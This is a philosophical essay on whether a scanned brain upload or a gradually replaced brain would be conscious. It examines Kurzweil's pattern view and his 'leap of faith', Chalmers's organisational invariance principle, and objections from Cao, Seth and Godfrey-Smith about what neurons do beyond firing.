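# Does It Take a Leap of Faith to Call a Copied or Replaced Brain Conscious?

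## Conscious experience, patterns and the kinds of brain copy

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, means scanning a person's brain and running a model of it on a computer. A related proposal is to leave the brain in the skull and replace its neurons with electronic parts, a few at a time, until no living neurons remain. Nobody has done either to a human. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether the copy would have experiences or only behave as though it did. People who expect it to have experiences usually hold the pattern view, that a mind is a pattern of organisation that different materials could carry. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is one of them, and he calls his acceptance of the view a leap of faith. How large a leap he needs depends on how well the fact that a brain is conscious supports the conclusion that its copy would be too.

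### Experience and why it is hard to observe

Consciousness here means subjective experience. When someone has a headache, a bystander can see her frown and ask for an aspirin, and a neuroscientist with good enough instruments could follow the activity of her neurons. But the headache also hurts, and only she feels the hurt. Philosophers call such felt qualities, like the hurt of a headache or the look of red, *qualia*. Both sides of the present dispute use the philosopher Thomas Nagel's definition from *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. A person with a headache meets this definition, and a stone presumably does not.

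Nagel chose bats because few people doubt that bats have experiences, but nobody can say what those experiences are like. A bat finds its way by sonar. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in his mouth, but that tells him only what it would be like for *him* to behave as a bat does. Any competent observer can learn the physical facts about a bat's brain, whereas facts about its experience belong to a particular point of view. Nagel found a milder form of this problem between people. He could not know what experience is like for a person deaf and blind from birth, though he didn't doubt that such a person has experiences.

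The problem is harder for copies, because we don't know whether they have experiences at all. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) observes that if we knew a system's complete physical structure, we might be able to tell whether it is alive and whether it is intelligent, but that knowledge seems to leave open whether it has experiences, and we have no "consciousness meter" to check. He notes that one can accept this gap in what we can work out and still believe that everything in the world is physical. An examiner could record an upload's answers, its complaints and the state of its circuits, but all of this would be outward evidence. The complaints would be weaker evidence than a person's, since a copy that does whatever the original did will complain of headaches whether or not it feels pain.

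A copy that played chess and told jokes as well as the original would show that it was intelligent, but that wouldn't settle whether it was conscious either. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, and consciousness as, at least primarily, something else.

### Which properties of a brain make it conscious?

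Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that experience depends on the brain in some lawful way. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, separates two questions about the laws involved. The first is about their strength, meaning whether the physical facts make experience strictly necessary or the link is a further law of nature, like the law of gravity. The second is about their shape, meaning which physical properties experience depends on. The dispute about copies concerns the second question. A brain is warm and wet, with cells that metabolise and a particular chemistry. It also has a functional organisation, which is the pattern of cause and effect among its parts, inputs and outputs. A silicon device might share that organisation but none of the other properties.

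Functionalists answer that a system's organisation is what counts, and that its substrate, the material it is made of, matters only so far as it supports that organisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple example, in which pain is whatever state tends to be caused by bodily injury and tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, if no stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. In humans the firing of a certain kind of nerve fibre may fill this role. If a silicon-based state filled it in a Martian, then on this definition the Martian would be in pain too. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. It separates functionalism from the identity thesis, which equates each type of mental state with one type of neural state. The identity thesis seems to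 imply that a creature with a very different brain could not share our pains, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation.

A critic can accept every item in that list of causes and effects and still feel that it leaves out the hurt. Nagel thought so, because one could ascribe the same functional states to robots that behaved like people and felt nothing. Someone who expects copies to be conscious can concede this point about what pain is, as long as the right organisation always brings experience with it in the actual world. Chalmers, for example, believes both that experience is something over and above the physical facts and that any system with the same organisation as a conscious brain, at a fine enough grain, would have the same experiences. In the debate about copies, then, functionalism need only mean the weaker claim that the right causal or computational organisation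 is enough for consciousness, whatever the substrate.

Some functionalists also hold that the organisation that matters is computational, so running the right algorithm would be enough for consciousness. Seth calls this computational functionalism. The case for a conscious upload on an ordinary digital computer depends on this view. The case for a conscious replaced brain may not, because the artificial parts could in principle reproduce things that an algorithm leaves out or only approximates. Seth's candidates include continuous electromagnetic fields and the fine timing of events.

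On the biological view, consciousness depends on living or neural processes that silicon would lack. Chalmers describes theorists who hold that no nonbiological system could ever be conscious. Seth thinks only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and adds that life need not be carbon-based. He doesn't rule out a conscious artefact, but says it may have to be closer to a biological system than conventional digital computation allows. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, thinks the approach is indispensable but objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If Kleiner is right, much of the biological view would require the builder of a conscious copy to find out which property matters and include it.

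Appeals to imagination have not changed minds on either side. The philosopher Ned Block pointed out that the population of China might be arranged to have the functional organisation of a brain, and he found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Chalmers replied that it seems just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce a mind, and yet they do. He adds that we have no idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but we have no idea how a neural one could be either, and he knows of no principled difference between them. He concludes that we should by default take both to be capable of consciousness. This seems right as a reply to mere bafflement, but it is a weaker reason for the default, because the one case of consciousness each person is certain of, their own, runs on neurons. A better argument would start from that case and move away from it in small steps,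 as the thought experiments about replacing neurons try to do.

### Three ways to make a copy

Chalmers uses the word "uploading" for three procedures that differ a good deal in what happens to the original.

In gradual replacement, tiny devices enter the brain and each attaches to a single neuron. The device learns how that neuron behaves and what it connects to, and takes its place once it can imitate it well enough. The devices then move on to other neurons. The new parts might be silicon circuits in the neurons' positions, or processes in an outside computer that exchange signals with the brain by radio. The replacement could take hours or years, and the person might be awake throughout. The result is a replaced brain still connected to the same body.

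A destructive scan begins with a brain that has stopped working. Technicians freeze it and scan it layer by layer, recording where the neurons lie and how they connect. They load this record into a computer model that accurately simulates how neurons behave over time. The resulting copy is an upload, and the original brain no longer exists by the time it first runs.

The third possibility is a scan that leaves the original alive. It would need something like functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks activity in a living brain, but with enough resolution to capture the dynamics of neurons and synapses. When Chalmers first published his account in 2010, he did not see such technology coming soon, and current imaging still lacks the resolution. After such a scan, the person would get up from the scanner and could talk with the upload.

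He also considers rebuilding a person from records such as video, writings and the testimony of friends. Such a system might reproduce the person's manner without reproducing the organisation of their brain, so an argument that starts from the brain gives weaker support for calling it conscious.

Gradual replacement leaves a working system at every stage, so one can ask what its experience is like at each one. A scan produces a file, which is then run as a program, with no series of working systems between the brain and the program. An argument that succeeds for a gradually replaced brain therefore does not automatically apply to an upload, even if both end up with the same organisation.

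### Conscious, or the same person?

People often ask whether they would survive uploading. Chalmers points out that this combines two questions, whether the upload would be conscious and whether it would be them. A story in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* separates the two. A traveller steps into a Teletransporter, which destroys his body while recording the exact state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds a perfect Replica out of new matter. Some readers think he has travelled to Mars, while others think he has died and the Replica is someone else. Later, a new scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, with a damaged heart and a few days to live, and he talks to his Replica on a screen.

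Both sides of the dispute over this story accept that the Replica has experiences. He is flesh and blood, and he tries to comfort the dying man. They disagree about whether the two are numerically identical, meaning one and the same person rather than two people exactly alike. Parfit's *The Unimportance of Identity* gives the example of two white billiard balls, which can be exactly alike but are still two balls. Chalmers makes the same point with a perfect twin, who would have the same conscious states as he has but whose death he would survive. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers reports, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that teletransportation is survival, and 31 per cent towards the view that it is death.

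People most easily confuse the questions of identity and consciousness when they consider gradual replacement. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) dispute the common view that gradual replacement preserves a person's identity while scanning and copying produces somebody else. One could agree or disagree with them without having an opinion on whether either product feels anything. Gradual replacement matters in the debate about identity because it maintains continuity between the earlier person and the later one, but that continuity is not evidence about whether the later one has experiences. It matters in the debate about consciousness because of its intermediate stages.

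The question here is whether the copy is conscious. Anyone who cares about survival also needs to answer it first, because Chalmers thinks that if all that remains of a person is an upload without consciousness, that person has arguably ceased to exist.

### What we can describe and what nature allows

The statement that a copy "could" lack consciousness is ambiguous, because "could" can mean logically possible or naturally possible. Something is logically possible if one can describe it without contradiction, and naturally possible if the laws of nature allow it. A stone that drifts upwards when released in an empty room is logically possible, but the law of gravity makes it naturally impossible.

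Most people can imagine a brain of chips that works exactly as a human brain does but has no inner life. Chalmers grants that this description makes sense, and that it may refute the strongest forms of functionalism, on which an experience is a functional state or the meaning of "pain" already settles whether such a brain feels it. He denies that we can learn much about actual chips from it. We can also describe a world without relativity, he remarks, but that doesn't show that Einstein was wrong. Many philosophers likewise think an unconscious physical replica of a person is logically possible, but would still expect any real replica to be conscious. Nagel had allowed for this in a footnote to his remark about robots, where he wrote that perhaps anything complex enough to behave like a person would in fact have experiences, but that nobody could discover this by analysing the concept of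 experience.

A sceptic about conscious copies must do more than tell a coherent story about a mindless one. Those who think a copy would be conscious must also support their view, because it is a claim about natural laws, and we lack the measurements that would usually support such a claim. Chalmers therefore offers plausibility arguments, meant to show that denying consciousness to a copy has consequences that are hard to believe. He concedes that proof is generally unavailable in this field, where one cannot even disprove the hypothesis that only one conscious being exists.

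Seth also distinguishes the two kinds of possibility, and he thinks it plausible that consciousness and intelligence are independent in both senses. This does not contradict Chalmers, whose principle applies only to systems that share the brain's organisation in fine detail. An intelligent machine might work quite unlike a brain, in which case the principle would not apply to it.

Replacing a neuron with a chip may never be technically feasible, perhaps because there is too little room. Chalmers does not think this would weaken the thought experiment, because it concerns what the laws of nature connect with experience. Feasibility does matter a great deal to anyone hoping for an actual copy.

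The argument that a copied brain would be conscious starts from Kurzweil's version of the pattern view. It then needs an account of what a replacement part must preserve, and a reason to think that a chip can preserve it. Two thought experiments follow. In one, chips gradually replace the neurons of a conscious brain. In the other, a switch moves part of the brain's work back and forth between neurons and chips. Both concern a replaced brain, so a separate step must extend the result to a scanned and simulated brain. A reader needs all of these steps to judge whether believing that the copy is conscious goes beyond the evidence, and how someone who is still unsure should treat a copy or decide whether to become one.

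## Kurzweil's pattern view and his leap of faith

In a symposium talk that *Partisan Review* printed in 2000, Kurzweil imagines that engineers have scanned his brain and rebuilt him as a machine. The replica introduces himself as Ray Kurzweil, who grew up in Queens and went to MIT. Kurzweil asks whether the replica continues his own consciousness, and answers no, because the biological Kurzweil is still around and would probably be jealous of the replica. He also asks whether the replica is conscious at all, which he calls a difficult issue. He predicts that by the 2030s and 2040s machines that claim to be conscious will be convincing enough to make the issue a practical one. Twelve years later he answered yes to this second question, and called his answer a leap of faith.

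### A person as a pattern

In *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?* (2002), the slides for a conference talk in Tucson, Kurzweil called his philosophy "patternism". It holds that a person is a pattern that persists while the matter carrying it changes, like the pattern of water in a stream. He gives the biology behind this comparison in *How to Create a Mind* (2012). Neurons last for years, but their molecules are replaced within a month. Some filaments in a neuron's branches last about forty seconds, and receptors at synapses last about five days. Kurzweil thinks people persist in the same way as the Charles River, which we still call the same river from one day to the next though all its water is new.

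Kurzweil's figures show that a person does not depend on any particular atoms. They are weaker evidence on whether the *kind* of material matters, because a living neuron replaces its worn-out proteins with more protein. Someone who holds the biological view of consciousness could accept all the figures.

Kurzweil also thinks that consciousness is an emergent property of a complex physical system, one that the whole has although no single part does. In his view it comes in degrees, with a dog having somewhat less of it than a human, and an ant much less than a dog. He believes that a computer that emulated the complexity of a human brain would be conscious in the way a human is.

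### Apparent and subjective consciousness

Kurzweil's main distinction is between apparent and subjective consciousness, which he set out in a debate at MIT with David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale (*Gelernter, Kurzweil debate machine consciousness*, 2006). An entity has apparent consciousness if it appears conscious, and an examiner can test for that. Kurzweil favours the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge who converses with it cannot tell it from a person. He thinks skill at mathematics or investment would not be enough to pass, because the machine would also have to be funny, express affection and handle the subtle cues of human emotion.

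Subjective consciousness, or consciousness in Nagel's sense, means having experiences. Kurzweil argues that nobody could build a detector for it without building in a philosophical assumption. The philosopher John Searle, who regards consciousness as a biological process, would want the detector to check for neurotransmitters. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who puts less weight on what a system is made of, might have it check whether the system contains a model of itself. Both detectors could work as designed and still give different results for the same robot. Kurzweil makes a similar point in *One Half of an Argument*, his reply on Edge to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. He grants that scientists can match patterns of brain activity with people's reports of their experiences, but denies that this measures the experiences themselves.

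Gelernter agreed that consciousness is subjective. He defined it by mental states that don't need to have a visible function, as when someone recalls a memory just to enjoy it. Kurzweil replied that brain scanners increasingly reveal the activity behind such private moments. But a scan of a machine would still show only its activity, not whether it was conscious. Later in the debate, Kurzweil conceded that passing even a very rigorous Turing test would not prove that a machine was conscious. He said he would accept that anything that seemed conscious was conscious, but called this "a philosophical and not a scientific position".

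The moderator, roboticist Rodney Brooks, asked Gelernter what would convince him that a digital computer was conscious, and asked Kurzweil what would convince him that digital hardware was not good enough. Neither could say. Gelernter admitted he knew of no general test, and Kurzweil talked instead about how well computers can model chemical processes.

### The leap and Kurzweil's reasons for it

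In *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil states his "own leap of faith" in one sentence: "once machines do succeed in being convincing" when they talk about their qualia and conscious experiences, "they will indeed constitute conscious persons." The leap is therefore about convincing machines, and the sentence does not mention brains or patterns.

He came to this position through a thought experiment. In it, you meet a robot or an avatar whose emotional reactions are completely convincing. She laughs at your jokes, and you believe her when she speaks of her fears and longings. Kurzweil says that if someone threatened to destroy her and she reacted with terror, he would feel for her as he would for a human. He thinks nearly everyone would, whatever they might say in a philosophical debate. He points out that cinema audiences already sympathise with robots such as R2-D2 and WALL-E.

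This is good evidence for his prediction that people will come to accept such machines as conscious, but poor evidence that the machines will *be* conscious. Audiences worry about WALL-E even though nobody thinks the animated figure feels anything, so our sympathy is not a reliable guide to what has experiences. Kurzweil also retells Chalmers's thought experiment about zombies, beings that act just like people but have no experiences. He agrees that no amount of questioning at a cocktail party would expose one.

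Kurzweil has sometimes separated the prediction that we will accept machines as conscious from the claim that they will be conscious. In ISCID's *Live Moderated Chat* (2002), he made the prediction but called it "a political and psychological prediction, not necessarily an ontological one". Elsewhere he combines the two. In *A conversation on creating a mind* (Kurzweil, 2022), a dialogue he seems to have written about a decade before that date, he says that we will accept emotionally convincing machines as conscious persons and then calls the Turing test "a valid test of consciousness".

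His dates are also part of the prediction. In 2012 he expected the first convincing machine in 2029. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, The New Republic's review of his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, describes him as more confident than ever that people and machines will merge, as he had forecast. But a machine could arrive on schedule and behave exactly as he forecast without having any experiences.

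Kurzweil's other reason for the leap is practical. Much of morality and law depends on who is conscious. I may smash my furniture, but I may not treat my dog however I like, because the dog can suffer. To act, we need some view about which things have experiences, and Kurzweil writes that we could not get up in the morning without a leap of faith on the matter.

### What he means by a leap of faith

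A leap of faith can mean believing something without proof, believing it more confidently than the evidence warrants, or deciding to treat something as conscious. Belief without proof is too common to count as a leap of faith. Nobody has proved that the sun will rise tomorrow, but the evidence that it will is overwhelming. Deciding to treat something as conscious may involve no belief at all. Similarly, a hunter who can't tell whether a shape in the trees is a deer or a man should hold his fire, and he can do so without deciding which it is.

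Kurzweil mainly uses "leap of faith" to mean belief that goes beyond the evidence. He first applies it to other people's theories, such as the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff's proposal that consciousness arises in microtubules, the thin threads that give a cell its structure. Kurzweil finds the evidence for this weak, and compares the step from microtubules to consciousness with the religious doctrine that a supreme being bestows souls. He then says that all such theories are leaps of faith and that we should be honest about our own. He holds that tests can detect only apparent consciousness, so any belief about subjective consciousness goes beyond what they can show. The philosopher Tom McClelland accuses both believers and deniers of a similar leap.

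Kurzweil sometimes seems to describe a decision instead, as when he says that he "will accept" convincing machines as conscious persons. But in the sentence about the leap, he says that they will *be* conscious persons, which wouldn't have to be true for someone to decide to treat them well. His remark about getting up in the morning supports only the decision, because the need to act may oblige someone to treat the terrified robot as conscious without making it more likely that she is. Andrea Diem-Lane, in an essay also called *How to Create a Mind*, compares the leap about machines with the one people make about each other, although other people have brains like ours and the robot may not.

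### A copy and a gradual replacement

In the same chapter, Kurzweil tells two stories about identity. In one, a group scans your brain while you sleep and builds a mind with the same contents in a nonbiological body. He calls the result You 2. In the morning you watch You 2, who remembers your life and likes the new body. You would object if the group offered to dispose of your original body, so Kurzweil initially concludes that You 2 is conscious but somebody else.

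In the other story, surgeons replace a small part of your brain with an electronic unit, and you are still you. You then have another part replaced, and another, until nothing biological remains. You never disappear, no new person arrives, and neither you nor your friends notice any break. Kurzweil concludes that the person at the end is still you.

The two conclusions conflict, because the person at the end of the replacement has the same patterns and connections as You 2, in the same sort of material. If You 2 is somebody else, the replaced person should be too. Kurzweil left this dilemma unsolved in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), where he wrote that copying him and then destroying the original would be the end of him, but that this was equivalent to replacing him gradually. By 2012 his solution was to withdraw what he had said about the copy. He now wrote that You 2 *is* you,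 and that there are simply two of you.

In Parfit's example, two billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. Likewise, two people with separate experiences cannot be numerically one person, so Kurzweil's solution must use "you" for a pattern that can exist in several copies, as a novel can. That use is consistent, and it fits what he calls his leap of faith on identity, that a person persists through the continuity of a pattern of information. But the sleeper who wakes up beside You 2 still has good reason to refuse to be disposed of.

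Neither story gives much reason to think the product is conscious. In the story of the copy, Kurzweil spends only a few lines on the question, saying that You 2 shows all the subtle cues of a feeling person and so must be conscious if you are. In the replacement story, he relies on neither you nor your friends noticing anything wrong. But you would report that all was well whether or not you felt anything, just as the copy would complain of headaches either way. Chalmers addresses this difficulty in his argument from neuron replacement by asking what someone would experience halfway through the process.

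Kurzweil also points to people who already have implants. Nobody thinks a deaf person stops being conscious on receiving a cochlear implant, and he said in the ISCID chat that no clear line separates such devices from a fully artificial brain. But a cochlear implant sends signals to the auditory nerve of someone whose brain is otherwise intact, so it shows only that a conscious brain can use electronic input, which nobody disputes. The lack of a clear line is also weak evidence that a fully artificial brain would be conscious, because small changes can add up to a real difference, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

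### Convincing behaviour and sameness of pattern

Kurzweil decides whether something is conscious by how convincingly it behaves, and who it is by its pattern. He seldom has to choose between these criteria, since You 2 both behaves like you and shares your pattern, but other cases would force him to. Engineers might build a mimic of the kind Chalmers considers from a dead woman's letters and videos. If it talked about its feelings well enough to convince her family, it would pass Kurzweil's behavioural test without sharing her pattern. A faithful upload of her should meet both criteria, but if its makers ran it with no way to speak or move, it would still share her pattern and could convince nobody.

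Kurzweil treats convincing behaviour as sufficient for consciousness but not necessary, so he doesn't take such an upload's silence as evidence that it isn't conscious. He writes that if a machine with alien goals failed to move him, this might reflect his own limitations more than the machine's. He also describes surgical patients who seemed unconscious under anaesthetic but later accurately repeated what their surgeons had said.

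The mimic is a harder case for Kurzweil. He writes that if a convincing nonbiological entity is conscious, then consciousness must come from its overall pattern and not from its substrate. The claim about the substrate follows, since the entity isn't biological. But if *every* convincing machine is conscious, however it works inside, then no particular pattern is needed beyond whatever produces the behaviour. To conclude that consciousness comes from a brain-like pattern, Kurzweil must also claim that only something organised much like a brain could be so convincing.

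Kurzweil came close to this claim in the debate. Gelernter had argued that he could carry out any program himself, one instruction at a time, and saw no reason to think that a new consciousness would appear when he did. Kurzweil answered that a program able to converse well would be immensely complex, and that consciousness emerges from that complexity. Gelernter admitted that he didn't know what would happen if he worked through billions of pages of instructions, but he found Kurzweil's claim arbitrary. I think most readers would agree that Gelernter had the better argument here, because a long program and a brain can be complex in different ways.

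Gelernter also said that we attribute minds to other creatures because they resemble us. Kurzweil replied that a machine built by working out how the brain processes information would in some ways resemble us more than animals do, and would also act more like us. The likeness in processing is a better argument than the likeness in behaviour, but the Turing test doesn't examine what happens inside a machine. Gelernter then objected that the test measures only performance, whereas he attributes a mind to someone asleep or unconscious because he can see that the person is a creature like himself. Kurzweil conceded in response that passing the test would not prove a machine conscious. Gelernter later added that a machine in Turing's test is instructed to pass itself off as human, so what it tells the judge about its feelings doesn't show what they are.

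*Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* (2013), Prospect's review of *How to Create a Mind*, quotes the sentence about the leap, with "when" in place of "once", and draws from it the absurd conclusion that if a machine fools you into believing it is conscious, then it is conscious. Taken literally, this is a contradiction, since to fool people is to make them believe something false. But the complaint still holds when worded more carefully, because how convincing a machine is depends partly on its audience. A chatbot may convince a lonely customer but not an engineer, and whether it has experiences can't depend on which of them is talking to it.

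Kurzweil's best reply is that convincing behaviour is a sign of consciousness, not what makes a machine conscious. This is consistent with his view, which already allows that a machine could be conscious and convince nobody. But he would then have to explain why the sign is reliable. That is difficult for machines in general, because a designer can aim directly at the behaviour, as the makers of the mimic did. He can say more about an upload, because its makers set out to copy a brain. If they succeed, the upload complains of a headache because something in it plays the part that pain played in the original. Its complaints would then have the same kind of cause as the original's, unlike the mimic's.

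This reply relies on sameness of pattern, rather than convincing behaviour, to argue that a machine is conscious. Kurzweil could then no longer cite convincing machines as evidence for the pattern view, because he would be using that view to explain why their behaviour should convince us. He would need a separate reason to think that a copy of the brain's pattern has the brain's experiences.

Kurzweil would also have to say how detailed the copy must be. In the debate he said engineers could in theory model a brain neuron by neuron, but he didn't think this was necessary. He said that once they understood the important algorithms in each region, they could implement them more efficiently with their own methods. A machine built this way might talk and reason as the original did, though none of its parts corresponded to individual neurons. It would share the brain's pattern at the level of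 whole regions but lack the fine-grained organisation that Chalmers's principle requires.

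## What a replacement part must preserve, and whether a chip can do it

Kurzweil's copy reproduces the brain region by region. Chalmers usually has a closer match in mind, in which each neuron is replaced by a part that does the same local job. Whether a chip could be such a part depends on what that job includes.

### Components, states and rules

Chalmers defines a system's functional organisation by the number of components, the states each component can be in, and how each component's next state depends on outside inputs and the earlier states of all the components. The definition also covers how the system's outputs depend on the components' states. It leaves out what the components are made of and what being in a given state physically involves.

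A network of three units shows how this works. A, B and C can each be on or off, and a signal comes in from outside. A will be on at the next moment if the signal is present and C is off now. B will be on next if A is on now, and C will be on next if B is on now. A muscle contracts whenever C is on. If 1 means on and 0 means off, the network starts at 000. While the signal lasts, it goes through 100, 110, 111, 011 and 001, then returns to 000 and repeats. In each cycle, the muscle is contracted for three moments and relaxed for three.

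Three neurons could do this. "On" would mean firing. A sensory nerve would excite A, A would excite B, B would excite C, and C would inhibit A strongly enough to silence it. Three small electronic circuits could do it too. "On" would then mean a high voltage, and a gate would let the signal through to A only while C's voltage was low. Both devices have the same functional organisation, but they are functional isomorphs only when they are also in corresponding states. If the neurons are at 110 while the circuits are at 001, they are not isomorphs at that moment, even though they follow the same rules. Chalmers adds this condition because his sleeping twin would otherwise count as his isomorph without sharing his experiences.

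A film of three lamps flashing in the right order would not have this organisation, because lamp C in the film does not make lamp A go out. Even with real causes, the definition may be too easy to satisfy. Seth reports Derek Shiller's objection that if we may divide a system into any parts we like, a bucket of water might briefly have the organisation of a brain. Shiller would therefore restrict what counts as a part, for example to things that play their roles through causal powers of their own. He suspects that non-biological systems in general may have trouble meeting such restrictions. The three circuits seem to meet the restriction about causal powers, since each is a separate piece of hardware, but it is less clear whether the parts of a computer program do.

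### How fine is fine enough?

Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance holds that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same quality. The grain matters because a system has a different organisation at each level of detail. At a very coarse level, a brain has two components, its hemispheres. If that level were enough, two thermostats that affected each other in the right way might count as having the same organisation as a person.

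Chalmers considers a description of a system detailed enough if it determines how the system would behave in any circumstances. He thinks describing a brain at the level of neurons is probably enough, and that a coarser description might be too.

The three-unit network shows what goes wrong when the grain is too coarse. If we describe the network only as something that contracts a muscle for three moments in every six while a signal lasts, a timer attached to a motor fits the description. But if the signal is interrupted for one moment just after A has come on, the network goes from 100 to 010, then to 101, and keeps alternating between those last two states after the signal returns. The muscle now contracts every other moment, whereas the timer resumes its old rhythm. The timer reproduces the network's undisturbed behavior but not its response to a disturbance. A coarse copy of a person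 might likewise get through an ordinary conversation but react quite differently from the original to a sleepless night.

Chalmers's test of grain has the odd consequence, though, that very different mechanisms can count as having the same organisation. An engineer could replace all three units with a single memory cell that holds a number from 0 to 7, plus a table that gives the next number. This device would respond to every signal exactly as the network does, including interruptions. If we describe the network as one component with eight states, it has the same organisation as the device, and that description determines all the behaviour of both. By the same reasoning, a single component with an extremely long table could count as a person's isomorph. Chalmers's own thought experiments about brains treat neurons as the components, and anyone who uses his principle to argue about copies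 should do the same. Otherwise the copy need not resemble a brain inside, and there is no longer a reason to compare it with one.

### What a neuron does besides firing

In Chalmers's thought experiment, tiny transducers convert electrical signals and chemical ions into a digital signal. The replacement chip computes a response, and other devices convert that response back into electricity and chemicals. He says the replacement will not change the organisation as long as the chip has the right input/output function.

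If a neuron did nothing but fire or stay quiet, its function would be fairly simple. The online essay *Is the mind a program?* calls the idea that patterns of neural firing alone govern the mind the "neuron doctrine". In *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism* (2022), the philosopher Rosa Cao collects evidence that neurons do much more than fire.

A substitute for a neuron has to copy only what affects the later states of other components or the system's outputs. Cao reasonably adds the changes a neuron makes to itself, because they alter how it will respond later. The following table applies this test to the main activities that Cao and other critics mention.

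| Activity of the living cell | What a substitute would have to copy |
|---|---|
| Local spikes in dendrites, the cell's branches, which can release transmitter without affecting the cell body | The behaviour of each branch, perhaps as a component in its own right |
| Release of nitric oxide and other substances that spread beyond the synapse | The effect on every cell the substance reaches |
| Passage of molecules directly into a neighbouring cell through a gap junction | Whatever the molecules change in the neighbour's later activity |
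| Slow chemical signalling, and changes in synapses with use | The way past activity alters later responses |
| Exchange of signals with astrocytes, a type of glial cell | The astrocytes' influence on the neuron, and its influence on them |
| Electric fields and rhythms that extend across many cells | Any effect of the field on when cells fire |
| Metabolism, including fuel use and repair | Its effects on signalling, but not the chemistry for its own sake |

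Nitric oxide is a hard case because it passes freely through cell membranes. Seth, drawing on Cao, says a silicon replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. He adds dopamine and noradrenaline also act over large areas of the brain.

The metabolism row is the most open to dispute. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels which found that some spikes protect a neuron from a build-up of reactive oxygen species, damaging by-products of its chemistry. He concludes that a neuron's firing cannot be separated from its metabolism. A chip has no such by-products, but it would still have to send these spikes, because the neighbouring neurons receive them along with all the others. It could perhaps do this by keeping a running estimate of how much of the by-products the living cell would have accumulated. It would then need to model the cell's metabolism, but would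 not need a metabolism of its own. The example therefore shows that a chip would have to do more than it first seemed, but not that only a living thing could do it.

Glial cells raise a similar issue. Astrocytes help to regulate synapses, and Cao cites work on fruit flies in which they directly controlled startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals. Chalmers had already allowed for this, saying that if glial cells play a real part, they belong to the functional organisation and must be replaced too. The definition can easily include them, but an engineer would have many more parts to build.

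Mixed systems may be harder to build than fully artificial ones. A chip next to a living neuron has to supply it with real chemicals and respond to the ones it releases. In Chalmers's thought experiment, once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, an ordinary digital connection can replace the transducers between them. So even if engineers could build an artificial brain with the right organisation, they might not be able to build every partly biological stage leading to it.

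### Can the job be separated from the cell?

Cao argues that a function limits which things can perform it. Early functionalists thought it overwhelmingly probable that creatures with very different bodies could share the same mental states. Cao thinks this seemed more plausible than it was, partly because philosophers illustrated it with functions that had a single, clear purpose. But cells and molecules evolved to do several jobs at once. ATP, for example, carries energy inside cells, but neurons and astrocytes also use it as a signal. As later functions came to rely on quirks of earlier ones, any substitute had to meet more requirements.

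Cao's example of colour shows how such requirements can rule out a material indirectly. The brain's greyish-pink colour plays no part in how it functions. But probably no set of materials could both look green together and do everything the brain does, so a green duplicate would still be impossible. Silicon might be ruled out in the same way, even if there is nothing magical about flesh.

She also doubts that a computer could make up the difference by brute force, since simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. But a chip need not follow every molecule if a simpler rule gives the same results. Cao quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who thinks biological systems keep their functions stable even though their cells are constantly disturbed. If so, the patterns that matter may lie at a middle level, like the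 spiral of a tornado, and a different material might be able to carry them. Cao doubts that it could for the whole brain, but she is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, objects to the idea of a perfect functional duplicate because he thinks functional similarity comes in degrees. If an artificial neuron responds a millisecond late, or two processes fall slightly out of step, we can say how similar the systems are, but it makes no sense to ask whether the duplicate is "perfect". He complains that functionalists tend to ignore timing. The three-unit network supports his complaint, since its rules don't specify whether a moment lasts a millisecond or an hour. He expects that as engineers replaced more neurons, small differences would accumulate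 inside the system and in its behaviour, and we would have no reason to assume that experience stayed the same.

When Godfrey-Smith presented this argument, Chalmers answered with a point from his book *The Conscious Mind*. Neurons are noisy, so a brain never performs an operation exactly the same way twice. A substitute whose responses fall within the brain's own range of variation does as well as the brain can reliably do. Godfrey-Smith replied that neurons also change with use, so effects too small to matter in one operation compound over time. But the effects of the brain's own noise would also compound, so the original brain could have developed differently too. Systematic differences would be more worrying, such as a chip always learning a little too slowly.

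Godfrey-Smith admits that his objection doesn't show that biological details matter to consciousness, or even that a present-day computer couldn't reproduce everything important. He suspects that they do matter because of the large-scale electrical rhythms of nervous systems. He describes an experiment in which Grabowska and colleagues showed flies a large and a small object flickering at different rates. The flies usually attended to the large one. When the experimenters activated a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the small object more attractive, the flies attended to it more often, and their brains' own 20–30 Hz rhythms synchronized with its flicker. Similar rhythms change in sleep and under anaesthesia. He conjectures that felt experience depends on combining such diffuse rhythms with signals sent from cell to cell, and that an artificial system would need physical rhythms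 of this kind, not a model of them. He has no firm answer to an objection from Block, who asked why the flickering lights around us don't obviously affect our experience if the rhythms matter so much.

Godfrey-Smith's earlier argument, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, concerned much smaller processes. He describes the inside of a cell as a molecular storm, in which water molecules strike any larger molecule trillions of times a second. The cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions, unlike a machine whose rigid parts push one another. He presents his doubts about minds in other materials as compatible with functionalism, because he questions whether those materials could do the same things.

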